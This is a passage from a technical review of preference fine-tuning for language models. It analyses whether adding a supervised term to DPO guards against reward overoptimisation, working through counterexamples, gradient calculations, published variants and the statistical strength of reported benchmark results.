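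The maximin objective reaches this policy even when the class contains only r1 and r2. If the learner chooses its policy first, the opponent picks r1 when the policy favours a2 and r2 when it favours a1, so the learner does best to treat the two responses alike. Its guaranteed advantage over π_ref, after the KL penalty, is then 0.178. If the opponent chooses the reward first, the learner can favour the response which that reward favours, and the guaranteed advantage rises to 0.267. Because the two values differ, the maximum and minimum can't be exchanged in this example. The bound for the maximin objective still holds here, but the corollary for DPO+SFT doesn't apply.

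Huang and colleagues find their result surprising because the optimistic version of the objective, which reverses the sign of the SFT term, does not require convexity. In the pessimistic version, the order in which the policy and the reward are chosen matters, because an opponent picks the reward to make the outcome look bad. The order doesn't matter in the optimistic version, where both are chosen to make the outcome look good.

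### From one value of β to all values

A larger β would keep the policy from putting too much probability on a2, so Huang and colleagues use the other prompt to show that a larger β also loses reward. On that prompt, a0 has a small reward ζ under both reward functions and the other responses have none. If β is too large, the policy doesn't move all its probability to a0 and loses part of ζ.

The argument splits into two cases at β = 1/(2 ln n), which is 0.109 for n = 100. When β is at or below this value, the policy loses at least 1/16 of a unit of reward, averaged over the two prompts, by giving the worthless response. When β is above it, Huang and colleagues set ζ = ln 2/(2 ln n). The policy then gives a0 at most two thirds of the time on the other prompt and loses at least ln 2/(16 ln n), which is only 0.009 for n = 100.

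A loss of 0.009 is small, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that for large β their example doesn't show DPO+SFT failing with unlimited data. They object to how slowly the loss shrinks. A loss proportional to 1/ln n halves only when the number of comparisons, n, is squared, whereas their pessimistic variant of DPO has a loss of order 1/√n on the same problem.

With 60,000 comparisons the dividing line lies at 0.045. The theorem of Liu and colleagues prescribes β = 0.004, at which the policy for r2 gives the worthless response almost every time. At β = 0.1, a common setting in practice, the same policy gives it about 0.2% of the time and the loss comes from excess caution. (The problem changes with n, because Huang and colleagues make the rare responses rarer as the dataset grows.)

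### How much the counterexample proves

The construction breaks the tie between r1 and r2 against the learner, which may look like a trick. If the learner tossed a coin instead, it would lose almost nothing on average. The policy for r1 earns about 0.80 and the policy for r2 about 0.20, so the mean is 0.499, compared with the safe 0.5. But the guarantee against a bad outcome still fails for n = 100 and β = 0.1.

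Small changes to the example show that the failure does not depend on an unlucky tie-break. If r2 gives a2 a reward of 0.99 instead of 1, there is no tie. The SFT term selects r2 because the advantage under r2 is smaller, and the policy gives the worthless response 57% of the time for every positive SFT weight. Alternatively, suppose there are ten rare responses, each with probability 0.1% under π_ref, and ten candidate rewards, each highest for a different one of these responses. A random choice among the rewards is wrong nine times out of ten, and in datasets that contain none of the ten responses, the average shortfall against the safe policy is 0.09.

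A more serious reply is that the reward class is unlike a language model. Each function in it rates either a1 or a2 as excellent, and none can represent doubt about which. A network can lower the probabilities of two unrelated responses at once, which is all the midpoint requires here. If every response had its own adjustable score, the class would be convex and the failure could not occur. Large networks are closer to this case than a class of two functions is.

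Being close to convex is not automatically enough, though. Let G be the difference between the values of the two games, π̂ the maximin policy and π_r̂ the policy that DPO+SFT returns. The KL penalty implies

KL(π̂‖π_r̂) ≤ G/(ηβ).

In the example, G/η is 0.267 − 0.178 = 0.089, and dividing by β = 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.89. With the theorem's settings for N = 60,000, R = 1 and a class of 1,000 rewards, ηβ is about 0.00002. For the inequality to guarantee a divergence below 0.1, G would have to be below two millionths, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69. The guarantee weakens as the SFT weight shrinks. The inequality gives only an upper limit, though, and the two policies may be much closer.

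Whether the exchange holds for an actual language model thus remains a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues prove their result under assumptions they call mild. Huang and colleagues give neural networks as the standard example of a class that may not be convex, and Barla and colleagues likewise list the result as holding only for convex classes. They are right about the theorem, because Corollary 5.7 has a premise that is unproved for a network of fixed size. But the counterexample shows only that DPO+SFT fails for some non-convex classes, not that it fails for language models.

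### Does the learner have to know the data distribution?

Barla and colleagues also object that DPO+SFT relies on knowing the distribution that produced the recorded responses, or on a baseline policy that this distribution covers. If the chosen responses serve as the baseline, they argue, the assumption amounts to knowing the data distribution. They conclude that DPO+SFT loses its guarantee on UltraFeedback, where other models, including GPT-4, wrote the responses.

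The SFT term requires samples from the baseline distribution, but not knowledge of the distribution itself. It averages −log π_θ(y|x) over baseline responses, which the developer can compute from the model in training without knowing how likely GPT-4 was to write its answers. The prescribed η and β don't involve the data distribution either.

The data cover this baseline almost automatically. Half of all recorded responses are chosen ones, so for any prompt, no response is more than twice as common among the chosen responses as in the data overall. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the data distribution, then C_pair² ≤ 2C, with C now measured against that distribution instead of π_ref. Liu and colleagues make the related argument that it is enough for the chosen responses to cover the target, because either response in a pair could have won.

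The remaining gap is that the theorem uses the exact average over the baseline policy, while training uses the average over the recorded chosen responses. By a standard uniform bound, the resulting error is of order R · ι/√N, the same rate as the theorem's but without the factor (1 + e^R)².

The objection does hold when π_ref is the baseline and did not produce the data. Barla and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has three responses. The data distribution gives them probabilities of 4%, 93% and 3%, and the second is the best. The reference policy gives the third a probability of 99.95%, so its coverage coefficient measured against the data is about 33. An SFT term on responses from π_ref would imitate a poor answer, while one on the chosen responses would imitate the best answer, which makes up about 94% of them. The failures that Barla and colleagues describe in this problem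 are those of plain DPO and of Huang and colleagues' method, which assumes that π_ref produced the data.

A mismatch between π_ref and the data still weakens the theorem's guarantee through the term KL(π‖π_ref)/√N. If the target policy produces text like GPT-4's and its divergence from the reference policy is 100, this term adds 0.41 to the bound at N = 60,000, which is large when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

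UltraFeedback also departs from the theorem's assumption that the pair is selected first and the winner is then drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. In the version that Barla and colleagues use, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response and one of the other three became the rejected response, so the scores determined both which pair entered the dataset and which response won.

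## What the supervised term does during training, and the variants in use

The guarantee applies to the exact minimum of the DPO+SFT loss. Training moves towards that minimum in small steps and usually stops before reaching it, so the effect of the SFT term depends on how large its gradient is at each step compared with that of the DPO loss.

### The gradient

When the SFT term imitates the chosen responses, the gradient of the combined loss is

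∇L = −E[(βs + α) ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − βs ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)], with s = σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)).

Here s is the weight that DPO gives to the pair. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the implicit reward margin grows, while α stays fixed. Since α = ηβ, the coefficients on the chosen and rejected responses are β(s + η) and βs, so the balance between the two losses depends only on η and s. The table shows the SFT term's pull on the chosen response as a multiple of DPO's.

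| Margin | s | η = 0.005 | η = 0.05 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 211 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1,494 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 5.5 | 55 | 10,976 |

At η = 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues use, the SFT term contributes more than the DPO term only when the margin exceeds 5.3. With β = 0.1, that margin corresponds to a gap of 53 between the two log-ratios. At a gap of 10, the SFT term contributes about 2% as much as the DPO term.

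Such a weak pull can still matter because the DPO loss doesn't change when the log-probabilities of both recorded responses rise or fall by the same amount. Only the SFT term resists a joint fall, and the DPO loss doesn't oppose it there. The two terms do compete wherever a parameter update that changes the probability of one response also changes that of the other.

The SFT term's effect changes during training even though its coefficient is constant. In a model with a separate score for each response, the term raises the chosen response's score at a rate proportional to 1 − π_θ(y_w|x), which falls to zero as the probability of that response approaches 1. A language model seldom gives a long text a probability near 1 unless it has memorised the text, and *Rethinking DPO* warns that overfitting becomes more likely when imitation dominates.

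### Does β change only the size of the gradient?

Liu and colleagues argue that β controls only the size of DPO's gradient, whereas the SFT term changes its direction. This is true for a single comparison, where β appears only in the factor βs that multiplies ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x).

When the gradient is summed over many comparisons, β affects its direction as well as its size, because β also determines how much each comparison counts. Suppose the log-ratio gap is 30 for one pair and −10 for another, which the model ranks wrongly. At β = 0.1 the weights are 0.047 and 0.731, so the second pair counts 15 times as much as the first. At β = 0.01 they are 0.426 and 0.525, so it counts only 1.2 times as much. If the two pairs' unweighted gradients are perpendicular and equal in size, the total gradients for these two values of β point 35 degrees apart. β leaves the direction unchanged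 only at the start of training, when every weight is 0.5.

Tuning β is not a substitute for adding the SFT term. In DPO's gradient, the coefficients on the chosen and rejected responses of a pair sum to zero for every value of β, whereas adding the SFT term makes them sum to α.

The formula also shows that the effect of a given α depends on β. Halving β with α fixed doubles η, and with it the influence of imitation.

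### One comparison and three responses

The three-response example of Liu and colleagues, mentioned with the derivation, is small enough to solve by hand. The reference policy gives the best response a, the middling response b and the worst response c with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and a beat b in the only comparison. The DPO loss is

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β).

The DPO loss approaches zero as π(b) does, however the policy divides the remaining probability between a and c. The SFT term, −α log π(a), is zero only when π(a) = 1, so for any positive α the combined loss is lowest when a has all the probability.

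But training with DPO alone would not necessarily make c more likely. If each response had its own score, raising a's score by 1 and lowering b's by 1 would give a, b and c probabilities of 82%, 11% and 7%, so c would lose probability too. For c to gain, the model would need parameters that link c to the recorded responses.

The example also does not show that pessimism is responsible for the good result, because imitating a with no preference loss minimises −log π(a) and gives the same policy.

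The two explanations predict different results if the SFT term imitates b, the response that lost. Plain imitation would always answer with b. But with η = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the DPO+SFT loss is lowest when the margin is 5.3, which makes a about e⁵³ times as likely as b, and c still has zero probability. The comparison determines the choice between a and b, while the SFT term only discourages moving probability away from the recorded responses. The pessimistic derivation predicts this for a small weight. At η = 1 the best policy gives a and b equally often, and at η = 10 it mostly imitates, answering with b 94% of the time.

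### How much weight it takes to stop displacement

*Rethinking DPO* argues that a small α doesn't correct DPO's faults, while an α large enough to correct them makes the SFT term dominate the update and moves the model away from π_ref. The SFT term's gradient doesn't contain π_ref, so the term itself doesn't limit how far the model moves.

The paper illustrates the dilemma by mapping the loss for a pair whose chosen response starts at a probability of 0.4 and whose rejected response starts at 0.1. At α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 the map looks like DPO's, at α = 1 it slopes in the desired direction, and at α = 10 the slope becomes extreme. The minimum is at the same point on all four maps, where the model always gives the chosen response. The weight affects how directly training moves toward that point, which matters because training usually stops early.

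For plain gradient descent on one pair, we can calculate the weight needed. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and let

ρ = (g_w · g_l)/‖g_w‖².

This is how much the rejected response's log-probability rises for each unit that the chosen one's rises when the model only imitates the chosen response. A small step on the DPO+SFT loss changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to s + η − sρ. Under DPO alone it falls if ρ is greater than 1, and the SFT term prevents the fall if

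η > s(ρ − 1).

For ρ = 1.2, the required η at the start of training is 0.1, a fifth of DPO's own weight of 0.5. Imitation would have to dominate from the beginning only if ρ were above 2. But η stays fixed while s may shrink, so imitation can come to dominate later. With η = 0.1, this happens once the margin passes 2.2.

Experiments with imitation alone suggest that ρ is often not far from 1. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses of a dialogue dataset raised the log-probabilities of the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on correct solutions to maths problems.

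The refusal example from the discussion of likelihood displacement shows how severe the dilemma can be. That model has a single parameter and at first almost always refuses, and the data rank its polite refusal above its curt one. With β = 0.1 and an SFT term on the polite refusal, training ends at these policies:

| η | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.005 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | nearly 100% |
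| 0.1 | 5% | 3% | 93% |
| 1 | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| 10 | 39% | 50% | 11% |

The two smaller positive weights barely restrain compliance. The two larger ones restrain it, but the curt refusal remains more likely than the polite one, so the model has not learned the preference in the data. Imitation alone would still leave compliance at 10%, because the single parameter cannot make the polite refusal common without also making compliance more likely. A real model is far less constrained, so this is a worst case.

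*Rethinking DPO* supports its argument with the common setting α = 1 and β = 0.1. DPO's coefficient on the chosen response is then at most 0.1, so the SFT term's coefficient is at least ten times larger. This holds for the loss as *Rethinking DPO* writes it, but Pang and colleagues, who use these two values, divide the SFT term by the number of tokens in the response. For a response of 200 tokens, the SFT coefficient on its log-probability is 1/200 = 0.005, a tenth of DPO's 0.05 at the start of training. The two coefficients become equal at a margin of about 2.9. Imitation could still eventually dominate, as *Rethinking DPO* predicts, but the factor of ten does not apply to Pang and colleagues' method.

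*Rethinking DPO* instead proposes replacing the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the policy and π_ref. Pushing the policy's probability of the rejected response towards zero then lowers the loss by only a limited amount, so the loss can fall further only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

### Published variants

Several groups arrived at an SFT term for practical reasons, some of them before the pessimistic derivations appeared. Their losses differ in more than the weight:

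| Method | Loss for one pair | Division by length | Weights | π_ref in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | L_DPO − ηβ log π(y_w) | no | η = 0.005 | yes |
| Pang and colleagues | L_DPO − α log π(y_w)/length | SFT term only | α = 1 | yes |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ(margin − λ max(0, −r̂(y_w))) | no | λ from 5 to 500 | yes |
| CPO | −log σ(β log π(y_w) − β log π(y_l)) − log π(y_w) | no | 1 for the SFT term | no |
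| ORPO | SFT loss − λ log σ(log odds ratio) | in the odds | λ from 0.1 to 0.25 | no |

Pang and colleagues train their model in rounds. In their experiments on grade-school maths problems, the current model generates 30 solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Solutions with the right answer become chosen responses and those with wrong answers become rejected ones, which gives 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The SFT term makes the model imitate mostly its own successful solutions, with a human-written solution added so that every problem has at least one. The model from the previous round is π_ref.

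Training within each round is offline, although the procedure as a whole is not, since each round brings new comparisons. Training also meets the theory's coverage assumption unusually well, because π_ref generated nearly all of the data. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the policy that keeps only its correct solutions has a coverage coefficient of 2. The labels fit the theory less well, because a correct solution is always preferred to an incorrect one, and the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent that with bounded rewards.

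The pessimistic derivation still holds when the supervised term is divided by response length. The best policy for a given reward can be found separately for each prompt, so η can vary between prompts. If each prompt has one chosen response, the division only makes η smaller for prompts with long responses. If a prompt has several, the division also gives the shorter ones more weight in the baseline policy.

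DPO-Positive, which Pal and co-authors proposed in 2024, adds its penalty inside the sigmoid and applies it only when the chosen response is less likely than under π_ref. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that the penalty's weight λ ranged from 5 to 500. For the earlier pair with log-ratios of −2 and −7, the DPO loss was 0.474 at β = 0.1, and DPO-Positive with λ = 50 raises it to 9.5. If both log-ratios were 2 higher, the chosen response would be as likely as under π_ref, so the penalty would be zero and the loss would stay at 0.474.

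The penalty still doesn't rule out displacement. *Rethinking DPO* notes that the loss can approach its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever positive probability the chosen response has. In the example, the loss returns to 0.474 if the rejected response's log-ratio falls from −7 to −107. The penalty also has no effect in the three-response problem. A policy that gives a and c half the time each has raised a above its original 0.45, so DPO-Positive gives it the same loss as DPO does. In this respect the penalty is weaker than an ordinary SFT term, which continues to act after the chosen response has regained its original probability.

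Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for machine translation. To avoid keeping a second model in memory and running it on every example, they replaced π_ref with a uniform distribution over responses, which cancels from the loss. To keep the policy close to the preferred translations, they started with a limit on its divergence from them and turned that limit into an SFT term with a weight of 1, though in an exact treatment the weight would depend on the limit. The preferred translation is the one that two automatic scoring models rate highest among three candidates, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by the model later trained with CPO.

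CPO has no reference model, but it is formally an instance of DPO+SFT with a uniform π_ref over texts up to some maximum length. The guarantee is then too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy that always gives one particular 100-token translation has a KL divergence of about 1,080 from the uniform distribution. With the 22,000 or so examples that Xu and colleagues used, the KL term alone would add about 7 to a bound on rewards between 0 and 1.

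The theory does not cover ORPO. Hong and colleagues add a small preference loss to an ordinary SFT loss, so one stage replaces both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They define P as the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and the response's odds as P/(1 − P). The preference loss falls as the ratio of the chosen response's odds to the rejected response's odds rises. This ratio is not an implicit reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), so the substitution that turns the maximin objective into DPO+SFT cannot be made.

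Imitation is the main component of ORPO. The weight on the preference loss was 0.1 for a Mistral model, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. That loss's gradient shrinks as the odds ratio grows, as in DPO, but it also contains a factor of 1/(1 − P) for each response. This factor strengthens the gradient as P rises, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 10 at P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues say at one point that it strengthens the gradient when P is low, which contradicts their own formula.

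Meta trained Llama 3, a large production model, using DPO plus an SFT loss on the chosen responses with a coefficient of 0.2 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss, because these tokens occur in both responses of a pair and DPO would push their probabilities up in one and down in the other.

### The weight in practice and in theory

The published weights are hard to compare because some apply to the log-probability of a whole response and others to its average over tokens. The next table converts them all to weights on the log-probability of a whole 200-token response, then divides by β to obtain η.

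| Setting | β | Weight per response | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem, for N = 60,000, R = 1 and 1,000 reward functions | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.0046 |
| Liu and colleagues, formula as published | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, if the code uses η as the whole weight | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, version divided by length | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Pang and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
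| Weight of 1 without division by length | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The second and third rows differ because Liu and colleagues, in describing their experiments, don't say whether their code multiplies η by β. They say only that they added the log-probability of the chosen responses to the DPO loss and selected η = 0.005. Their list of training settings appears to give β as 0.01 for the model trained on UltraFeedback and 0.05 for the other. At the start of training, if the code multiplies η by β, as in the formula, the chosen response's coefficient is only 1% larger than the rejected one's. If 0.005 is the whole weight, the chosen response's coefficient is twice as large for the UltraFeedback model and 20% larger for the other.

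A later version of the method, for maths and coding tasks, weakly supports the first interpretation. It divides the SFT term by length and uses a coefficient of 0.2, apparently with β = 0.5. For 200-token responses this corresponds to η = 0.002, which is closer to the value under that interpretation.

On that interpretation, the weight used in practice nearly matches the theoretical one, but only for a particular reward range and class size, as the previous section showed. In the theorem, the weight also falls as the dataset grows, whereas developers choose a value by trial and error. Pang and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round and kept 1 for all their experiments.

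Liu and colleagues report choosing η by held-out loss. This criterion is questionable because held-out loss tracked answer quality poorly in the Pythia experiments.

The option is still easily available to developers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook, gives a configuration for the widely used open-source training library TRL that combines the DPO and SFT losses, each with weight 1.0. At β = 0.1 and 200 tokens per response, equal weights correspond to η = 10 if the SFT loss is summed over tokens and η = 0.05 if it is averaged. In the refusal example, η = 10 would prevent the model from learning the preference, and η = 0.05 would do little to prevent compliance.

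## Experiments on whether the supervised term prevents overoptimisation

Several groups have trained the same language model with and without the SFT term, and most report better results with it. In some experiments chosen responses stay more probable, in others the final model scores higher on benchmarks, and in a few quality declines less as training continues. Only the last of these results is direct evidence about overoptimisation, and it has the least support.

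### What a fair test needs

A fair test for overoptimisation has to measure quality under both DPO and DPO+SFT at several points in training, or across runs that end at different distances from π_ref, because a single score at the end of training cannot reveal it.

Plotting quality against KL divergence helps separate two explanations for any benefit from the SFT term. If the term only slows the policy's movement away from the reference model, as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, DPO and DPO+SFT will follow the same curve, and a developer could get the same benefit by training for fewer steps. If the term works as pessimism, DPO+SFT should reach higher quality at the same divergence.

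Each method also needs its own tuning. DPO+SFT has one more setting than DPO, the SFT weight, so a comparison that tunes this weight but leaves DPO at its defaults favours DPO+SFT.

Finally, the experiments need a control trained only to imitate the chosen responses, with no preference loss. The chosen responses in UltraFeedback often come from much stronger models than the one in training, so imitation alone can improve a small model. Without this control, nobody can tell whether the SFT term corrected a fault in DPO or taught the model to write like GPT-4.

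No published comparison appears to meet all these requirements. The Pythia experiments of Rafailov and colleagues have the right form but no DPO+SFT arm, and no study seems to plot gold reward or win rate against KL divergence with and without the supervised term. The existing comparisons use models released between 2022 and 2024, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and how far their results carry over to current models is unknown.

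### Higher probability for chosen responses

Liu and colleagues compared their method, DPO+SFT, with DPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters. They followed the training recipes of Zephyr, a series of openly released chat models trained with DPO. They trained one copy of each model with DPO and another with DPO+SFT, using the same β, learning rate and batch size for both copies. The first model was a version of Mistral-7B already trained on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, which they trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The second was a version of Gemma-7B already trained on about 10,000 examples, which they trained for two epochs on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a mixture of public preference datasets.

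The log-probability of the chosen responses fell continually during training under DPO, but stayed notably higher for both models with the SFT term. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to overoptimisation, so they take the difference as evidence that the term alleviates overoptimisation.

The difference is weak evidence, because the SFT term is itself minus the log-probability of the chosen responses. Let L be the DPO loss and S the SFT loss. Suppose policy A minimises L and policy B minimises L + αS. Then

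L(B) + αS(B) ≤ L(A) + αS(A) and L(A) ≤ L(B), so S(B) ≤ S(A).

At the exact minimum, adding the term therefore cannot make the chosen responses in the training data less probable on average, whether or not the quality of the answers improves. The measured curves show the same result for ordinary training, which stops short of the minimum.

The same experiment shows that displacement can accompany a large improvement. The DPO version of the Mistral model assigned less and less probability to the chosen responses, yet GPT-4 preferred its answers to the starting model's in 77.3% of comparisons.

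The reverse can happen too. *Rethinking DPO* trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback, or about 640 pairs, for 100 epochs. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. With DPO+SFT (α = 1, β = 0.1), the probability of the chosen responses approached 100% and that of the rejected ones approached zero, but the KL divergence from the starting model was 347, only slightly less than DPO's 372.

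Adding the SFT term did not improve the model's answers. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the DPO+SFT model began with a wrong fraction and continued with a long chain of meaningless ones. The DPO model kept repeating the same line, while the starting model had at least reached X² = 9.

This result comes from a single prompt, and the learning rate was 50 to 100 times higher than in the paper's main experiments, so the model had probably memorised its few training pairs. The failure is better described as overfitting than overoptimisation. It still shows that a model can assign the chosen responses a probability close to 1 and give useless answers to other prompts.

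### The SFT term compared with data filtering

*Unintentional Unalignment* tests how the SFT term affects refusal, a behaviour that matters in itself. Under DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because both responses in most training pairs were refusals.

Razin and co-authors then compared two remedies. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses recovered part of the lost refusals. They recovered more by removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations and training on the rest with plain DPO.

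The partial recovery is some of the better evidence for the SFT term, because the refusal rate measures something different from the loss. It is also consistent with the one-parameter refusal model described earlier. The term puts the same upward pressure on the likelihood of every chosen response, whether or not the pair causes trouble, whereas filtering removes the pairs that do.

Pessimism explains little of why filtering works. The filter selects pairs by how similar the two responses are, regardless of how many comparisons support the preference. In this experiment, the harm came mainly from how the model's parameters link similar texts, so a method designed to handle uncertain rewards addresses it only indirectly.

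### Benchmark scores

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the quality of answers from DPO+SFT and DPO on 200 held-out prompts that they had not used to choose η. They discarded the prompts for which GPT-4 gave no usable verdict, which left 150. DPO+SFT beat DPO in 56% of these comparisons for the Mistral model and in 54% for the Gemma model.

The standard error of a win rate near 55% after 150 comparisons is √(0.55 × 0.45/150) = 0.041, or about 4 points, so the two results are 1.5 and 1.0 standard errors above 50%. Pooling them gives 55% of 300 comparisons, which is 1.7 standard errors above 50%. If the methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 8% of the time, so the results favour DPO+SFT but are not conclusive. The published percentages imply that a tie counted as half a win, which makes the true standard errors slightly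 smaller.

Liu and colleagues also used two standard chat benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to 160 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and the table gives win rates against a GPT-4 model with and without the correction for length. The last column gives the scores of the Zephyr models released by their original developers, who also trained them with DPO.

| Model and measure | Starting model | DPO | DPO+SFT | Released DPO model |
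|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.20 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% | 13.20% |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 4.69% | 17.27% | 21.01% | 10.99% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 | 7.72 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% | 14.78% |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 4.61% | 13.69% | 13.85% | 12.14% |

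DPO+SFT has the highest score in every row, but most of its leads over DPO are small. With 805 questions, a win rate of about 22% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 2 points. The length-controlled lead of 2.13 points for the Mistral model is therefore about one standard error, and the lead of 0.15 points for the Gemma model is negligible. The standard error of the difference is probably somewhat smaller than 2 points because both versions answered the same questions.

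For the Mistral model, the lead is 3.74 points without the length correction and 2.13 points with it. This suggests that part of the uncorrected gain comes from longer answers.

The released Mistral-based Zephyr and the DPO model of Liu and colleagues started from the same model and used the same preference dataset, but their length-controlled win rates differ by almost 8 points. Training details other than the SFT term can therefore change this win rate nearly four times as much as the term did.

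Measurements of the same model also vary. For the Mistral starting model, Cen and colleagues list an MT-Bench score of 5.30 and a length-controlled win rate of 8.01%, compared with 5.09 and 7.19% in the table. The 0.21 difference in MT-Bench score is twice DPO+SFT's lead over DPO for the Mistral model and about equal to its lead for the Gemma model. Some of this variation should cancel when one team evaluates both methods with the same judge, but a difference of a tenth of a point is still weak evidence.

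In the two cases with the smallest leads, Liu and colleagues also had the judge compare the two methods' answers directly. DPO+SFT won 57.8% of the MT-Bench comparisons for the Mistral model, about two standard errors above 50%. For the Gemma model on AlpacaEval 2, it won 52.0%, or 51.3% with the length correction, with a standard error of about 1.8 points.

In a further experiment, they trained the Gemma model with the length-averaged version of the SFT term, then tested it on maths, science and programming questions:

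| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP Plus (stricter tests) | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The gain on GSM8K is the clearest. The test set has 1,319 problems, so a lead of 4.6 points is about 2.4 standard errors. DPO left the score on this benchmark almost unchanged, so the gain is consistent with the model having learned some mathematics by imitating the chosen solutions. It doesn't indicate that the SFT term prevented damage from DPO.

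These results roughly agree, but they are not independent, because most of them compare the same two pairs of trained models. Liu and colleagues list a single random seed for their chat models and do not report how much results vary between runs. They tuned η but took the other settings, including β, from a published DPO recipe. A DPO run with a better β or an earlier stopping point might have closed gaps of this size.

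*Rethinking DPO* compares DPO+SFT with DPO. The paper proposes a rival method, so the team had no stake in DPO+SFT. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, then trained them with several preference losses for up to three epochs, keeping the best learning rate and number of epochs for each method. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a required format, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.95 with DPO+SFT and 25.25 with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.53 with DPO+SFT and 72.73 with DPO.

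IFEval has 541 prompts, so the share answered correctly has a standard error of about 2 points, well above the leads of 0.7 and 0.8 points. In a separate experiment, the small model was trained on a reasoning dataset and scored 26.91% on GSM8K with DPO+SFT and 27.45% with DPO. Here DPO led instead, by seven problems out of 1,319. With one training run per configuration, none of these three results shows a difference between the methods.

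The rival method in *Rethinking DPO* beat DPO+SFT by at most 1.2 points on IFEval and by 3.0 points on GSM8K. However, *Rethinking DPO* appears to use α = 1 for DPO+SFT in all its experiments, although its analysis of the loss emphasises how sensitive the method is to this weight. The comparison is therefore fairer to DPO than to DPO+SFT.

Choosing the best number of epochs for each method is a sensible way to compare the best models each can produce, but it also hides any decline after that point, which is the evidence needed to detect overoptimisation.

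### Whether imitation alone explains the gains

The largest reported benefit of the SFT term comes from Pang and colleagues, whose study also includes the control missing from most others. After one round of training Llama-2-70B-Chat on the same pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions, the methods gave these results:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% |
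| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3% |
| SFT on chosen responses only | 65.2% |
| DPO+SFT | 73.1% |

DPO+SFT scores 11.3 points higher than DPO, a difference of about six standard errors. A program checks the final answers, so a judge model's preferences cannot explain the difference. DPO+SFT also beats plain imitation by 7.9 points, or more than four standard errors, so both parts of the loss contribute. Imitating the chosen solutions before DPO did not help, which is consistent with the theoretical point that the SFT term has to act while the model is fitting the preferences.

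Pang and colleagues also found that the chosen solutions lost probability under DPO but not under DPO+SFT, and suggest that this may explain the difference in accuracy. This is plausible for maths problems, because a correct solution is by definition a good answer, and when it becomes less likely, an incorrect one often becomes more likely.

The experiment still doesn't test for overoptimisation. DPO finished above the starting model, and final accuracies don't show whether its accuracy had been higher earlier in training. DPO+SFT may have prevented a decline, or it may just have learned more from the same data.

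For conversational data, an informative control comes from a study that was not meant to provide one. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose a new preference loss, MMPO, and compare it with DPO. Let

a = log π_θ(y_w|x) + c_w and b = log π_θ(y_l|x) + c_l,

where c_w and c_l depend on the reference model and on fixed settings such as β, but not on the model in training. In their published code the loss for a pair is

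−log(e^a + e^b) − log σ(a − b).

Since log σ(a − b) equals a − log(e^a + e^b), the two log(e^a + e^b) terms cancel and the loss is −a. Apart from a constant, this is −log π_θ(y_w|x), the SFT loss on the chosen response, so the rejected response has no effect on training. For example, with a = −2 and b = −3, the two parts of the loss are 1.687 and 0.313, which add up to 2.

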